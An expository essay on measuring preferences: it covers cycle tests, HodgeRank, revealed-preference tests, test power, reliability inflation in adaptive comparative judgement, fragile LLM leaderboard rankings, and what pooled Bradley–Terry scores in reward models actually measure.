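Graded comparisons can contradict one another even when the order is consistent. Suppose a respondent says that A is better than B by 1, B is better than C by 1, and A is better than C by 0.5. All three answers fit the ranking A, B, C, but no utility function fits the amounts, because the first two answers imply that A is better than C by 2.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method now known as HodgeRank, which splits such answers into a part that comes from a utility function and a cyclic part. The stated differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A are 1, 1 and −0.5, which add up to 1.5. For any utility function they would add up to zero, because each option's utility is added once and subtracted once. The least-squares fit removes the 1.5 by subtracting 0.5 from each difference.

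| Difference | Answer | From a utility function | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B − C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C − A | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitted utilities are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so the best estimate of A − C is 1.0. The remainder is a pure cycle, in which each option beats the next by 0.5. The squares of the answers add up to 2.25, of which the utility function accounts for 1.5 and the cycle for 0.75, or a third of the total.

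Moss's regression on the researchers' answers uses the same least-squares calculation, with logarithms in place of the differences. If it used only Yagudin's four answers about items J, K, L and M, it would spread the discrepancy equally among those answers.

In larger graphs, Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part further, into inconsistencies within triangles and those that appear only around longer loops. In their example, food critics can't agree on the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistencies are mostly within triangles of similar foods, so the overall ranking is reliable for comparing the two groups but not for ordering the foods within them. By contrast, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 1, and nobody has compared the other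 two pairs, there are no triangles to check. The answers are entirely cyclic, and HodgeRank gives all four options the same utility.

A researcher could instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. In the last example, four rankings contradict only one answer each, so choosing among them would be arbitrary. Finding such a ranking also becomes extremely slow for large sets of options, whereas HodgeRank needs only a linear regression.

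Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the cyclic part as a measure of how far to trust the ranking. But random errors also produce a cyclic part, so its size alone doesn't show that someone's preferences are cyclic. Repeating some of the questions would show how much of the cyclic part could come from error.

### Choices from budgets

Economists often have records of purchases instead of pairwise comparisons. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, the first is at least as good to them as the second. If the second would have cost less, and the shopper always wants more of each good, the first must be strictly better to them, because they could have bought the second and spent the money left over on more of everything.

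In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function fits a finite list of such purchases exactly when these conclusions contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. If any such function fits, so does one in which extra amounts of a good never add more utility than earlier amounts, so such purchases can't refute the common assumption of diminishing returns.

Suppose bread costs $1 a kilo and cheese $2 in the first week, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 kilos of bread and 4 of cheese. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 kilos of bread and 2 of cheese. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. The first week's choice implies that the first basket is better, and the second week's implies the opposite, so no utility function that increases with both goods fits both choices.

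Afriat later proposed measuring how inconsistent such choices are by shrinking the budgets. With the full $10, the shopper rejected an affordable alternative at each purchase. If we count only alternatives that cost less than $8, the contradiction disappears. The shopper's efficiency is therefore 0.8, which we can read as wasting up to a fifth of the budget. A score of 1 means that the choices fit some utility function without shrinking the budgets.

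### What a failed test can mean

*Testing Transitivity* lists four explanations for violations of transitivity: random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals, and preferences that really are intransitive. Random errors should produce cycles in both directions. For example, if someone finds A, B and C equally good and picks at random, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A as often as the reverse. The violations Tversky found all ran in the predicted direction, which is hard to explain by error alone.

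If tastes change between questions, a separate utility function may fit the answers from each occasion, as one would for each of the supervisor's teaching days. Recording when and where people answer would help reveal such changes. Pooling answers from several people can also produce a cycle, even if each person's ranking is transitive.

Cycles can also arise when one person uses several criteria. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and other accessories, each of which seems worth its small extra cost. At the final price of $2,593, the buyer may prefer the basic car, because the accessories together aren't worth $504. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* reports that mixing different motivations in one test can also produce cycles. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that people's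 judgments of language models' answers can form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons, although the Bradley–Terry model used to train reward models assumes transitivity.

Tversky doubted that such choices were necessarily irrational. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, unless someone has designed the options to exploit the habit. If Tversky was right, a utility function might describe what the person would choose after more thought, but the cyclic answers alone don't show whether such a function exists or which one it is.

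Finally, a utility function may fit the answers if the options are described in more detail. "Coffee shop on Monday" and "coffee shop on Friday" can have different utilities, which removes the supervisor's cycle. But researchers can remove any cycle this way by treating "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different options. No set of answers could then fail the test, so researchers need a reason other than the cycle itself, such as the supervisor's timetable, to split an option.

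## How much does a passed test prove when comparisons are few?

A respondent who has no preferences among three items and flips a coin for each comparison will pass the cycle test 75 per cent of the time. The three flips have eight equally likely outcomes, and only two form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse).

With n items and every pair compared, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible sets of answers, and n! of them match a ranking. The table gives the resulting pass rates for people who answer by flipping a coin. The last column gives the share of people who pass who have a ranking, assuming that half of the people in a survey flip coins and the other half always follow a fixed ranking.

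| Items | Comparisons | Coin flips that pass | Passers with a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 90% |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 98% |

Passing the test with three items is very weak evidence that someone has a ranking, since it raises the probability from 50 to only 57 per cent.

The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If respondents answer by coin flip, nearly all of them fail a test of 15 comparisons covering every pair among six items, but 24 per cent pass if the researcher spreads 15 comparisons over five separate groups of three. If ten items form a ring and the respondent compares each with its two neighbours, a cycle appears only when all ten answers run the same way round the ring, so coin flips pass 99.8 per cent of the time. Coin flips always pass if the comparison graph has no loops. For example, nine comparisons can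 link ten items and give each a score, but they then form no loops and can't reveal an inconsistency. The sorting procedure in Sempere's experiment also ruled out cycles, even where the graph contained loops.

Someone with no real preferences might also follow a fixed rule instead of flipping a coin. If they always pick the item with the longer name, they will pass the test no matter how many items we add, as long as no two names are the same length.

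### Test power

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given kind of violation when one exists. When respondents answer by coin flip, the cycle test has a power of 25 per cent with three items and 88 per cent with five. Adding items increases power, but it also makes the test more likely to fail people who have preferences and occasionally slip. A respondent with a firm ranking of ten items who gives the wrong answer one time in 20 has only about a 16 per cent chance of completing all 45 comparisons without a cycle. For long surveys, it is therefore better to count the circular triads and compare the count with what coin flips would produce.

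Economists have the same problem when they test whether a shopper's purchases are consistent. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring the test's power by simulating shoppers who pick a basket at random from each budget. The test's power against random choice is the share of these shoppers who fail.

We can calculate the test's power for the shopper who had $10 in each of two weeks, with bread at $1 a kilo and cheese at $2 in the first week and the prices reversed in the second. Suppose a random shopper spends the whole $10 each week, and every split between bread and cheese is equally likely. The first basket would have cost less than $10 in the second week only if it contains more than 3⅓ kilos of cheese, which happens a third of the time. By the same reasoning, the second basket would have cost less than $10 in the first week a third of the time. The shopper fails only if both happen,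 so the power is 1/9, and 89 per cent of random shoppers pass the test.

If the shopper had $25 in the second week, the test's power would be zero. Every basket that $10 bought in the first week would cost less than $25 in the second, and no basket costing $25 in the second week would have been affordable in the first, so no pair of choices could be inconsistent. Purchase records from a period of rising incomes can easily have this property. When they do, a high pass rate results from the budgets and is not evidence that the shoppers have consistent preferences.

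Random choice is a convenient benchmark, but few people shop at random. A researcher who suspects a particular kind of inconsistency, such as the kind produced by the rule Tversky expected his students to follow, should simulate that kind instead of random choices.

### How much data a test of the model needs

A respondent who passes the cycle test may still violate the Bradley–Terry model, and a small sample will often fail to show it. Suppose the true frequencies are 80 per cent for A over B, 80 per cent for B over C and 80 per cent for A over C. Given the first two, the model requires 94.1 per cent for the third. If the respondent makes each comparison 20 times, as Tversky's students did, the discrepancy in the log odds will be about 1.4 standard errors on average. A conventional test at the 5 per cent level would detect it only about 30 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of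 the time would take about 77 comparisons of each pair.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, worked out how much data any test of this kind must have. They considered choices from sets of two or more options. The Bradley–Terry model extends to such choices if they satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option to a set doesn't change the odds between the options already in it. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they must still pick tea twice as often as coffee when water is available too. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries.)

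Economists have been testing the condition since the 1970s, with poor results. Seshadri and Ugander describe simulations in which the standard tests often rejected data that satisfied it, even in very large samples, and often accepted data that didn't.

Testing the condition is hard partly because there are so many ways to violate it. A person's choices might satisfy it in every set but one, so a test that has to catch any possible violation needs data on all the sets. Seshadri and Ugander proved that the number of choices needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the square root of d, the sum of the sizes of all the sets. If the sets include every combination of ten options, d is about 5,000. With 20 options it is about 10 million, and it more than doubles with each further option. The number of choices needed to guard against every violation therefore grows exponentially with the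 number of options, whatever test is used.

If respondents always compare items in pairs, the minimum number of comparisons needed to detect a violation grows only in proportion to the number of items, and it quadruples each time we want to detect a violation half as large. If the comparison graph has no loops, there is nothing to test. For example, any frequencies for A over B and for B over C fit some set of Bradley–Terry scores exactly, and only a comparison of A with C could contradict those scores.

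These are lower limits, so they don't show that any test can work with so little data. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, supplied one that does for pairwise comparisons. With n items and k comparisons of each pair, the smallest departure from the model that their test reliably detects shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). They also proved that no test can improve on that rate in the worst case. A survey of 40 items with two comparisons per pair (1,560 in total) therefore allows about as sensitive a test as one of 10 items with eight comparisons per pair (360 in total).

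Large surveys can thus test the model even if respondents see each pair only a few times. But Makur and Singh measure the departure over all pairs together, so a serious violation confined to three or four pairs out of a thousand could go unnoticed. Makur and Singh also show that a departure as small as order 1/√n can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from a ranking by each item's average chance of winning.

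### When earlier results determine the next pair

So far the pairs have been fixed in advance. Many schools and examiners now use comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly pick the better of two pieces of work and a program fits Bradley–Terry scores to their choices. In the adaptive version, the program uses earlier results to choose the next pair. It pairs pieces with similar scores, because a comparison between an excellent essay and a terrible one has a predictable result and adds little information.

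Users of the method judge its success by a figure called scale separation reliability:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the fitted scores)

Reliability is usually interpreted as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021), written by one of the method's originators, describes an early trial with 357 design portfolios. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6 per cent of the possible pairs. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and an average standard error of about 0.67, which gave a reliability of 0.95, very high for a school examination.

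The figure is too high when the pairing is adaptive, because adaptive pairing removes the comparisons most likely to contradict the first round. Suppose four essays are equally good and the judges flip coins. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive program then pairs the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. The four results can't form a cycle, however the coins land. If the program had instead paired A with D and B with C, wins for D and B would have completed a cycle. If it chose between these two pairings at random, a cycle would appear one time in eight.

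In a larger assessment, an essay that wins early by luck is then paired with other lucky essays. It has few chances to lose to the unlucky ones, and its wins count for more because its opponents have high scores. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, explain that this spreads the fitted scores further apart than the true ones. The standard errors may also really shrink. Both changes raise the reliability figure, but only the smaller standard errors are an improvement.

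In 2015, Tom Bramley of the exam research group Cambridge Assessment simulated adaptive assessments. According to *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015), even random judgements could produce a reliability above 0.8. The correct figure is zero, because random judgements contain no information about quality.

Real judges gave a less extreme result. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an adaptive and a non-adaptive study of English essays, and also had judges compare every pair within a subset of the essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97, but the complete set of comparisons implied 0.82. Taken literally, these figures mean that error made up 18 per cent of the variation in scores, not 3 per cent. The non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, yet its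 scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for different essays by the same students. Choosing between the two studies by reported reliability would therefore have favoured the adaptive one, with no gain in validity.

Another check is to have two separate teams judge the same work. If each team's scores had a reliability of 0.95 and both teams were judging the same quality, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports a study of International Baccalaureate essays in which the reliability was 0.95 but the correlation was only 0.64. In two studies of mathematics, reliabilities were around 0.9 and the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. The inflation in reliability evidently varies a lot, although some of the shortfall for the essays could be because the two teams were looking for different things.

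### How the method's users responded

The developers accepted the criticism. Kimbell describes a revised procedure that Rangel-Smith and Lynch published in 2018, after simulating assessments with different degrees of adaptivity. The original program paired portfolios about 0.67 points apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the better one would win about two times in three. The revised version keeps them at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart, so the better one wins roughly 82 to 92 per cent of the time. Rangel-Smith and Lynch also advised against trusting the reliability figure until each piece has been through 15 rounds of comparison with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation, but he questioned whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairing gives a trustworthy figure after a few more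 rounds.

The company that now sells the software is more confident. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* acknowledges that the inflation was real and says that refinements to the algorithm have dealt with it. It cites a 2025 study of spoken language by Wang and Zheng, in which reliability figures were high, two halves of the data agreed well, and the results also agreed well with conventional scoring. Neither of these checks depends on the reliability formula, so this is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from one application.

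The company's more recent advice is harder to reconcile with the fix. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* suggests planning for about ten comparisons per item and adding more rounds only if the reliability figure hasn't reached 0.8. Ten is fewer than the 12 to 15 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended before anyone relies on the figure. A school that follows this advice is most likely to stop in the early rounds, when the figure is most inflated.

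Other users have been more cautious. According to Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, stopped looking into an adaptive scheme of its own. Hamilton and Tawn think this gives up a real gain in efficiency and that better estimation could make adaptive pairing workable.

Their argument concerns the small adjustments that programs make to keep scores finite. The most common one pulls an item's score towards the middle according to the share of comparisons it has won. But under adaptive pairing, a strong essay is compared with other strong essays and may win only 12 out of 20. The adjustment then takes away 0.06 of a win. An alternative uses the essay's average estimated chance of beating each of the other essays, including those it was never compared with. If that average is 95 per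 cent, the adjustment is 0.27 of a win, more than four times as large.

Hamilton and Tawn tested four such adjustments in simulated assessments of 100 items, with 20 comparisons per item. All four worked well with random pairing, but only the alternative just described substantially reduced the bias when the program paired items with similar records. A further correction, which estimates the remaining bias from simulated repetitions of the assessment, removed most of it.

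Verhavert and colleagues change the pairing instead. They first score a reference set of essays without adaptive pairing and then fix those scores. The program compares each new essay only with reference essays of similar quality. If a new essay wins early comparisons by chance, it can't raise its opponents' scores, so the error doesn't spread. In a real assessment and in simulations, this method reduced the number of comparisons without stretching the scale. It requires a good reference set, which takes many comparisons to build but can be reused for several years if the task stays similar.

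### Two votes out of 57,477

Even with tens of thousands of answers, a ranking can depend heavily on a few of them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined 57,477 votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent, moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place in place of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

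Testing the removal of every possible pair of votes would have meant refitting the model about 1.65 billion times. Huang and colleagues instead use a linear approximation to the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores. They add up the largest estimated effects in the direction that would reverse the ranking, remove those votes, and fit the scores again exactly. The whole check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. Because the final fit is exact, any reversal the check finds is real, but it can miss some, so a ranking that passes might still be fragile.

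The most influential votes are surprising ones. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a loss with a predicted probability of 5 per cent pulls on the scores 19 times as hard as one with a predicted probability of 95 per cent. Both votes in question were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

The MT-bench ranking was much more robust. MT-bench consists of 80 questions written to test skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, and experts judged the answers. It had only 3,355 votes, but changing the top model from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 92 of them, or 2.7 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and careful questions explain the difference. These may well help, but MT-bench also covered only six models, and rankings are generally more robust when the top scores are further apart. The comparison can't separate these explanations.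 Rankings that don't rely on public votes can also be fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball results was enough to change the top team in a similar ranking.

Fragility of this kind is different from sampling error, the variation we would expect if we collected the same number of votes again. Huang and colleagues remove the votes whose loss most changes the ranking, whereas removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to change first place. Either problem can occur without the other. Suppose a million people vote between two models and split 505,000 to 495,000. The winner's lead is about ten standard errors, so chance is an implausible explanation, yet removing 10,001 of the winner's votes, about 1 per cent of the total, would reverse the result. If 20 people split 14 to 6, we would have to remove nine votes, or 45 per cent, to reverse the result, but coin flips would produce a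 split at least that uneven about 12 per cent of the time.

Both problems were probably present at the top of Chatbot Arena. If two votes can reverse the order of the first two models, the gap between them is so small that another 57,477 votes could easily reverse the order too. A reader who had treated the two as tied would not have been misled. But confidence intervals don't always show that a ranking depends on a small fraction of the votes. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards on which the intervals put a single model in first place, yet removing such a fraction meant that it no longer held that place alone.

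More votes of the same kind would eventually settle which of the two models has the higher Bradley–Terry score, so their order is identified even though this sample leaves it in doubt. Under-identification is a problem that more data of the same kind cannot fix. If a respondent makes a million error-free choices among tea, coffee and water, divided equally between the three pairs, the order is certain, and removing any 1 per cent of the choices would not change it. The respondent would pass every cycle test, and a fitted model would predict further choices perfectly, but the choices would not show where coffee, ranked second, falls between tea and water on the utility scale.

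## What does disagreement between people reveal?

Suppose 1,000 people each choose once between A and B, and 500 choose A. Perhaps everyone has the same changeable taste and would pick A half the time. Perhaps half of them always prefer A and the other half B. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, and people picked at random because the survey required an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that no analysis of the answers can tell these populations apart, however many people respond.

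Three quantities describe how a population responds to a question. The lean is the share of people who choose A minus the share who choose B, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.4 for a 70–30 split in favor of A. Each person also has a lean, which is their chance of choosing A minus their chance of choosing B. Lasting disagreement is the variance of these individual leans across the population. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of choosing A, and 1 if half the people always choose A and half always choose B. The no-preference share is the proportion of answers that would have been "equal", "neither" or a refusal if the survey had allowed those responses.

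The main theorem is about forced choices from people who each answer once. It assumes that anyone without a preference flips a fair coin. Such answers identify the lean μ, but lasting disagreement τ and the no-preference share α can take any values, from zero upwards, that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limit on α holds because coin flips add nothing to the lean, so all of it must come from the other answers. The limit on τ holds because τ + μ² is the average of people's squared leans, which can't exceed the share of answers that express a preference.

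With a 70–30 split in favour of A, μ is 0.4 and α can be anything up to 0.6, because the split could come from 40 per cent of people always preferring A and the other 60 per cent flipping coins. The same split arises if 70 per cent of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, which makes τ 0.84, or if everyone picks A 70 per cent of the time, which makes τ zero. Only a unanimous result rules out both lasting disagreement and missing preferences.

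The right response depends on which of these populations a researcher is studying. If the disagreement is noise, the researcher can average it out. If it is lasting, it may be better to offer different people different things. If people have no preference, the researcher may need to ask a better question.

### Asking twice and allowing "neither"

Asking each person the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement between people. If a person picks A with probability p, their two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Answers from two different people differ with probability 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p across the population. The between-person rate minus the average within-person rate is twice the variance of p. Lasting disagreement is the variance across people of their lean, 2p − 1, which is four times the variance of p, so the difference between the two rates is half of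 lasting disagreement.

For example, when a question splits people evenly, two people disagree 50 per cent of the time. If people contradict themselves 10 per cent of the time when asked again, the gap is 0.4 and lasting disagreement is 0.8. Asking 100 people twice gives this estimate a standard error of at most about 0.1, if we already know the split is even.

Asking people the same question repeatedly can't separate changeable tastes from missing preferences, because someone who has no preference and flips a coin contradicts themselves as often as someone whose taste changes from day to day. Letting people answer "neither" does separate the two, but it doesn't distinguish changeable tastes from two camps with settled, opposing preferences. The table shows why we need both repeated questions and a "neither" option.

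| Population | Different people disagree | Same person disagrees with themselves | Answers "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same changeable taste | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preferences | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. A rule that used only single forced choices did little better than chance at picking the right response to disagreement, and only a rule that used both repeats and abstentions was reliable. They generated the data from the same model as the theorem, so the simulations check the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

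The method assumes that a person's two answers are independent, apart from that person's own lean, and this may well not be true. Suppose people without preferences remember and repeat their first answer half the time, and otherwise answer at random. They will contradict themselves only 25 per cent of the time, and the formula will give a lasting disagreement of 0.5 where there is none. Asking the second time after a delay, with other questions in between, should reduce this error.

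People without a preference may also not choose each option equally often. Suppose that, of 100 people, 40 prefer B, 20 prefer A and 40 have no preference but pick whichever option comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 60–40, although people with a preference favour B by two to one. If the options were shown in random order, B would be expected to win 60–40.

Even a correct estimate of lasting disagreement doesn't explain why people disagree. They may have different values, or they may understand the question differently, like the researchers who told Sempere they weren't sure what "value" meant. Agreement doesn't show that people are right either, since they may all make the same mistake. Similarly, a person who answers "neither" may think the two options are equally good, be unable to compare them, or not want to answer.

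### Different rankings behind the same pairs

Suppose everyone has a firm ranking of three options. In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B.

| Rankings in the population | A over B | B over C | A over C | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half ABC, half CBA | 50% | 50% | 50% | Half A, half C |
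| Half BAC, half CAB | 50% | 50% | 50% | Half B, half C |

B is nobody's first choice in the population of ABC and CBA rankings, but it is the first choice of half the people in the other population. A canteen that wanted to serve everyone's favourite dish could therefore drop B only in the first population. If each person answered only one question, the canteen could not tell which population it was serving, even with unlimited pairwise comparisons. Repeating each question to the same person or allowing "neither" as an answer would not help, because everyone in both populations has strict preferences and answers consistently.

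*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves a similar result for people whose answers are noisy. Suppose people choose between a short, a medium and a long text. Half of them gain b units of utility for each step up in length, and the other half lose b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the size of b, so the answers look the same whether people have strong and opposite tastes or nobody cares about length.

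Asking each person to pick the best of all three solves the problem in this example. In the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Opposite tastes lower the medium text's share by the same amount, so they no longer cancel out. That share is 33 per cent if b is 0, 24 per cent if b is 1 and 12 per cent if b is 2.

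One choice per person, from three or more options, is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes if the number of people is unlimited and four conditions hold. Jeremy Fox and other economists proved this in 2012.

- Each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the model just described.
- The options shown to a person don't depend on that person's weights.
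- The features vary freely over some range around zero.
- Extreme weights are rare enough for the distribution's moments (its average, average square and so on) to determine it. The normal distribution meets this condition.

Researchers who can ask only about pairs could instead ask each person many questions. Each person would have to answer at least as many varied comparisons as there are features, with enough repetition to estimate how often they choose each option. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this unrealistic for reward models, which use a very large number of features.

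Researchers tested three-way choices on simulated people with one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person gave one answer, and a program sorted people into groups while training a separate language model for each group. With pairwise choices, the best models for the two opposite personalities predicted preferences with 52 and 55 per cent accuracy. With three-way choices, both reached 58 per cent, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65 to 63 per cent. Models trained on plenty of data from people whose personality was known reached 71 to 77 per cent, so the program did not group people accurately in this experiment, despite a theorem about unlimited data.

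The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of utility. In *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models*, Susan, Golrezaei and colleagues (2022) allow customers' preferences to be any mixture of rankings and let an online shop decide which items each customer sees. They prove that with four or more items, the shop may be unable to identify the mixture if each customer chooses only once, whichever sets of items it offers.

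Suppose half the customers in Leeds rank four items A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In York, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Whichever of these items a shop displays, each one sells as well in Leeds as in York. Asking each customer to rank any three of the items would also produce the same results in both towns. The towns differ in which preferences go together. People who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in Leeds, but D to C in York.

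We can learn which preferences go together by asking the same person about different pairs. Anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the population of ABC and CBA rankings, but prefers C to B in the population of BAC and CAB rankings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the mixture of preferences when utility is a weighted sum of features and some other mild conditions hold.

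Economists face a similar problem with lotteries. If everyone maximises expected utility, the share of people choosing each lottery from every possible set determines the distribution of their preferences. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) shows that this can fail when people may have other kinds of preferences. The choice frequencies may perfectly fit a population of expected-utility maximisers even if nobody is one. For one such class of preferences over three prizes, recording each person's choices from three pairs of lotteries is enough to determine the distribution.

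### What a pooled score measures

Researchers often ignore these differences and fit one set of Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, if every pair is compared equally often, these scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of winning against the others.

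The result holds because, as described earlier, the Bradley–Terry fit makes each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Raising an option's score raises its expected wins against every opponent, so an option that wins more often on average must have a higher score, whether or not the model is true. Pairs that are compared more often get more weight in this average.

A Borda count can rank an option first even though most people prefer another. If 60 per cent of people rank three options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, the Borda count ranks B first.

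| Option | Wins against | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 60%, C 60% | 60% |
| B | A 40%, C 100% | 70% |
| C | A 40%, B 0% | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to everything else. Without C, A would win 60–40. C might be only a clumsier wording of B, and Halpern and colleagues point out that answers generated by a language model often include many near-copies. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict. This amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which counts how many majority contests each option wins. A then comes first, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning changes the winner.

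Respondents can also gain by lying. If the people who rank A first pretend to prefer C to B, the averages become 60 per cent for A, 40 for B and 50 for C, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate a language model's answers could have the same incentive.

Borda counts also don't reflect how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of people would gain 1 unit of utility from having A instead of B, while 40 per cent would gain 10 from having B instead of A. If everyone reports their preference without error, A gets the higher score. But B is better on average, because choosing A would give an average gain of 0.6 and choosing B a gain of 4. The arithmetic is the same as for the diner who usually prefers the familiar restaurant, but here we are averaging over different people, so we also have to assume that their units of utility are comparable.

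Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American scheme for low-income students. A model trained on all users' pooled comparisons learns to mention it less, which helps the majority a little and harms poorer students a lot.

No method of fitting the scores would solve this problem in general. If the 40 per cent gained only 1 unit from B, everyone would still give the same answers, but A would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method using only such comparisons will, for some populations, rank the options differently from average utility, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every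 option. People differ far more about the Pell Grant than about most advice, so that example doesn't meet this condition.

Noise in people's answers gives some information about how strong their preferences are, but not always enough to identify the option with the higher average gain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people who would gain 1 from A choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who would gain 10 from B almost always choose B. A's share of the choices then falls from 60 to 44 per cent, and B correctly wins. But if 70 per cent of people would gain 1 from A and 30 per cent would gain 10 from B, A still wins with 51 per cent, although the average gain is 3 from B and only 0.7 from A. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference affects the result little more than a fairly strong one.

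Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that this method also follows the Borda count and can't recover average utility from anonymous comparisons.

Whether average utility is the right goal is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable options over divisive ones, which may be desirable or may just produce bland results. A developer who pools comparisons has chosen the Borda count over other rules, often without meaning to.

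Pooling can have practical effects even when the disagreement comes from the instructions. In one public dataset, half the comparisons reward helpful answers and half reward harmless ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts meant to draw harmful answers from a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 4 per cent of the time, while one trained on both sets did so 25 per cent of the time.

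They also developed a method that gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one score. When they combined the two sets without giving the method the instructions that applied, it attributed a larger share of the variation in utility to unrecorded causes. Scoring answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32 to 13 per cent in one version. The comparisons alone do not identify this range, because the method assumes that the utilities of the two answers vary independently.

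### What the Moral Machine left out

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should save when it couldn't save everyone. Its results suggested that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old, women over men and high-status people over low-status people. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the forced choices gave people no direct way to say that a car should ignore such differences.

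A follow-up study randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two surveys. One survey forced them to choose between options such as killing men to save women and killing women to save men, and its results closely matched those of the original experiment. The other added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

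These figures don't fit the assumption that people without a preference flip a coin. By the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, if a forced choice splits 87.7 to 12.3, at most 24.6 per cent of the answers can be coin flips. Most people who wanted cars to ignore gender must therefore have leaned towards saving women when they had to choose. They chose "treat equally" more as a third policy, which they preferred to the other two, than as a way of abstaining.

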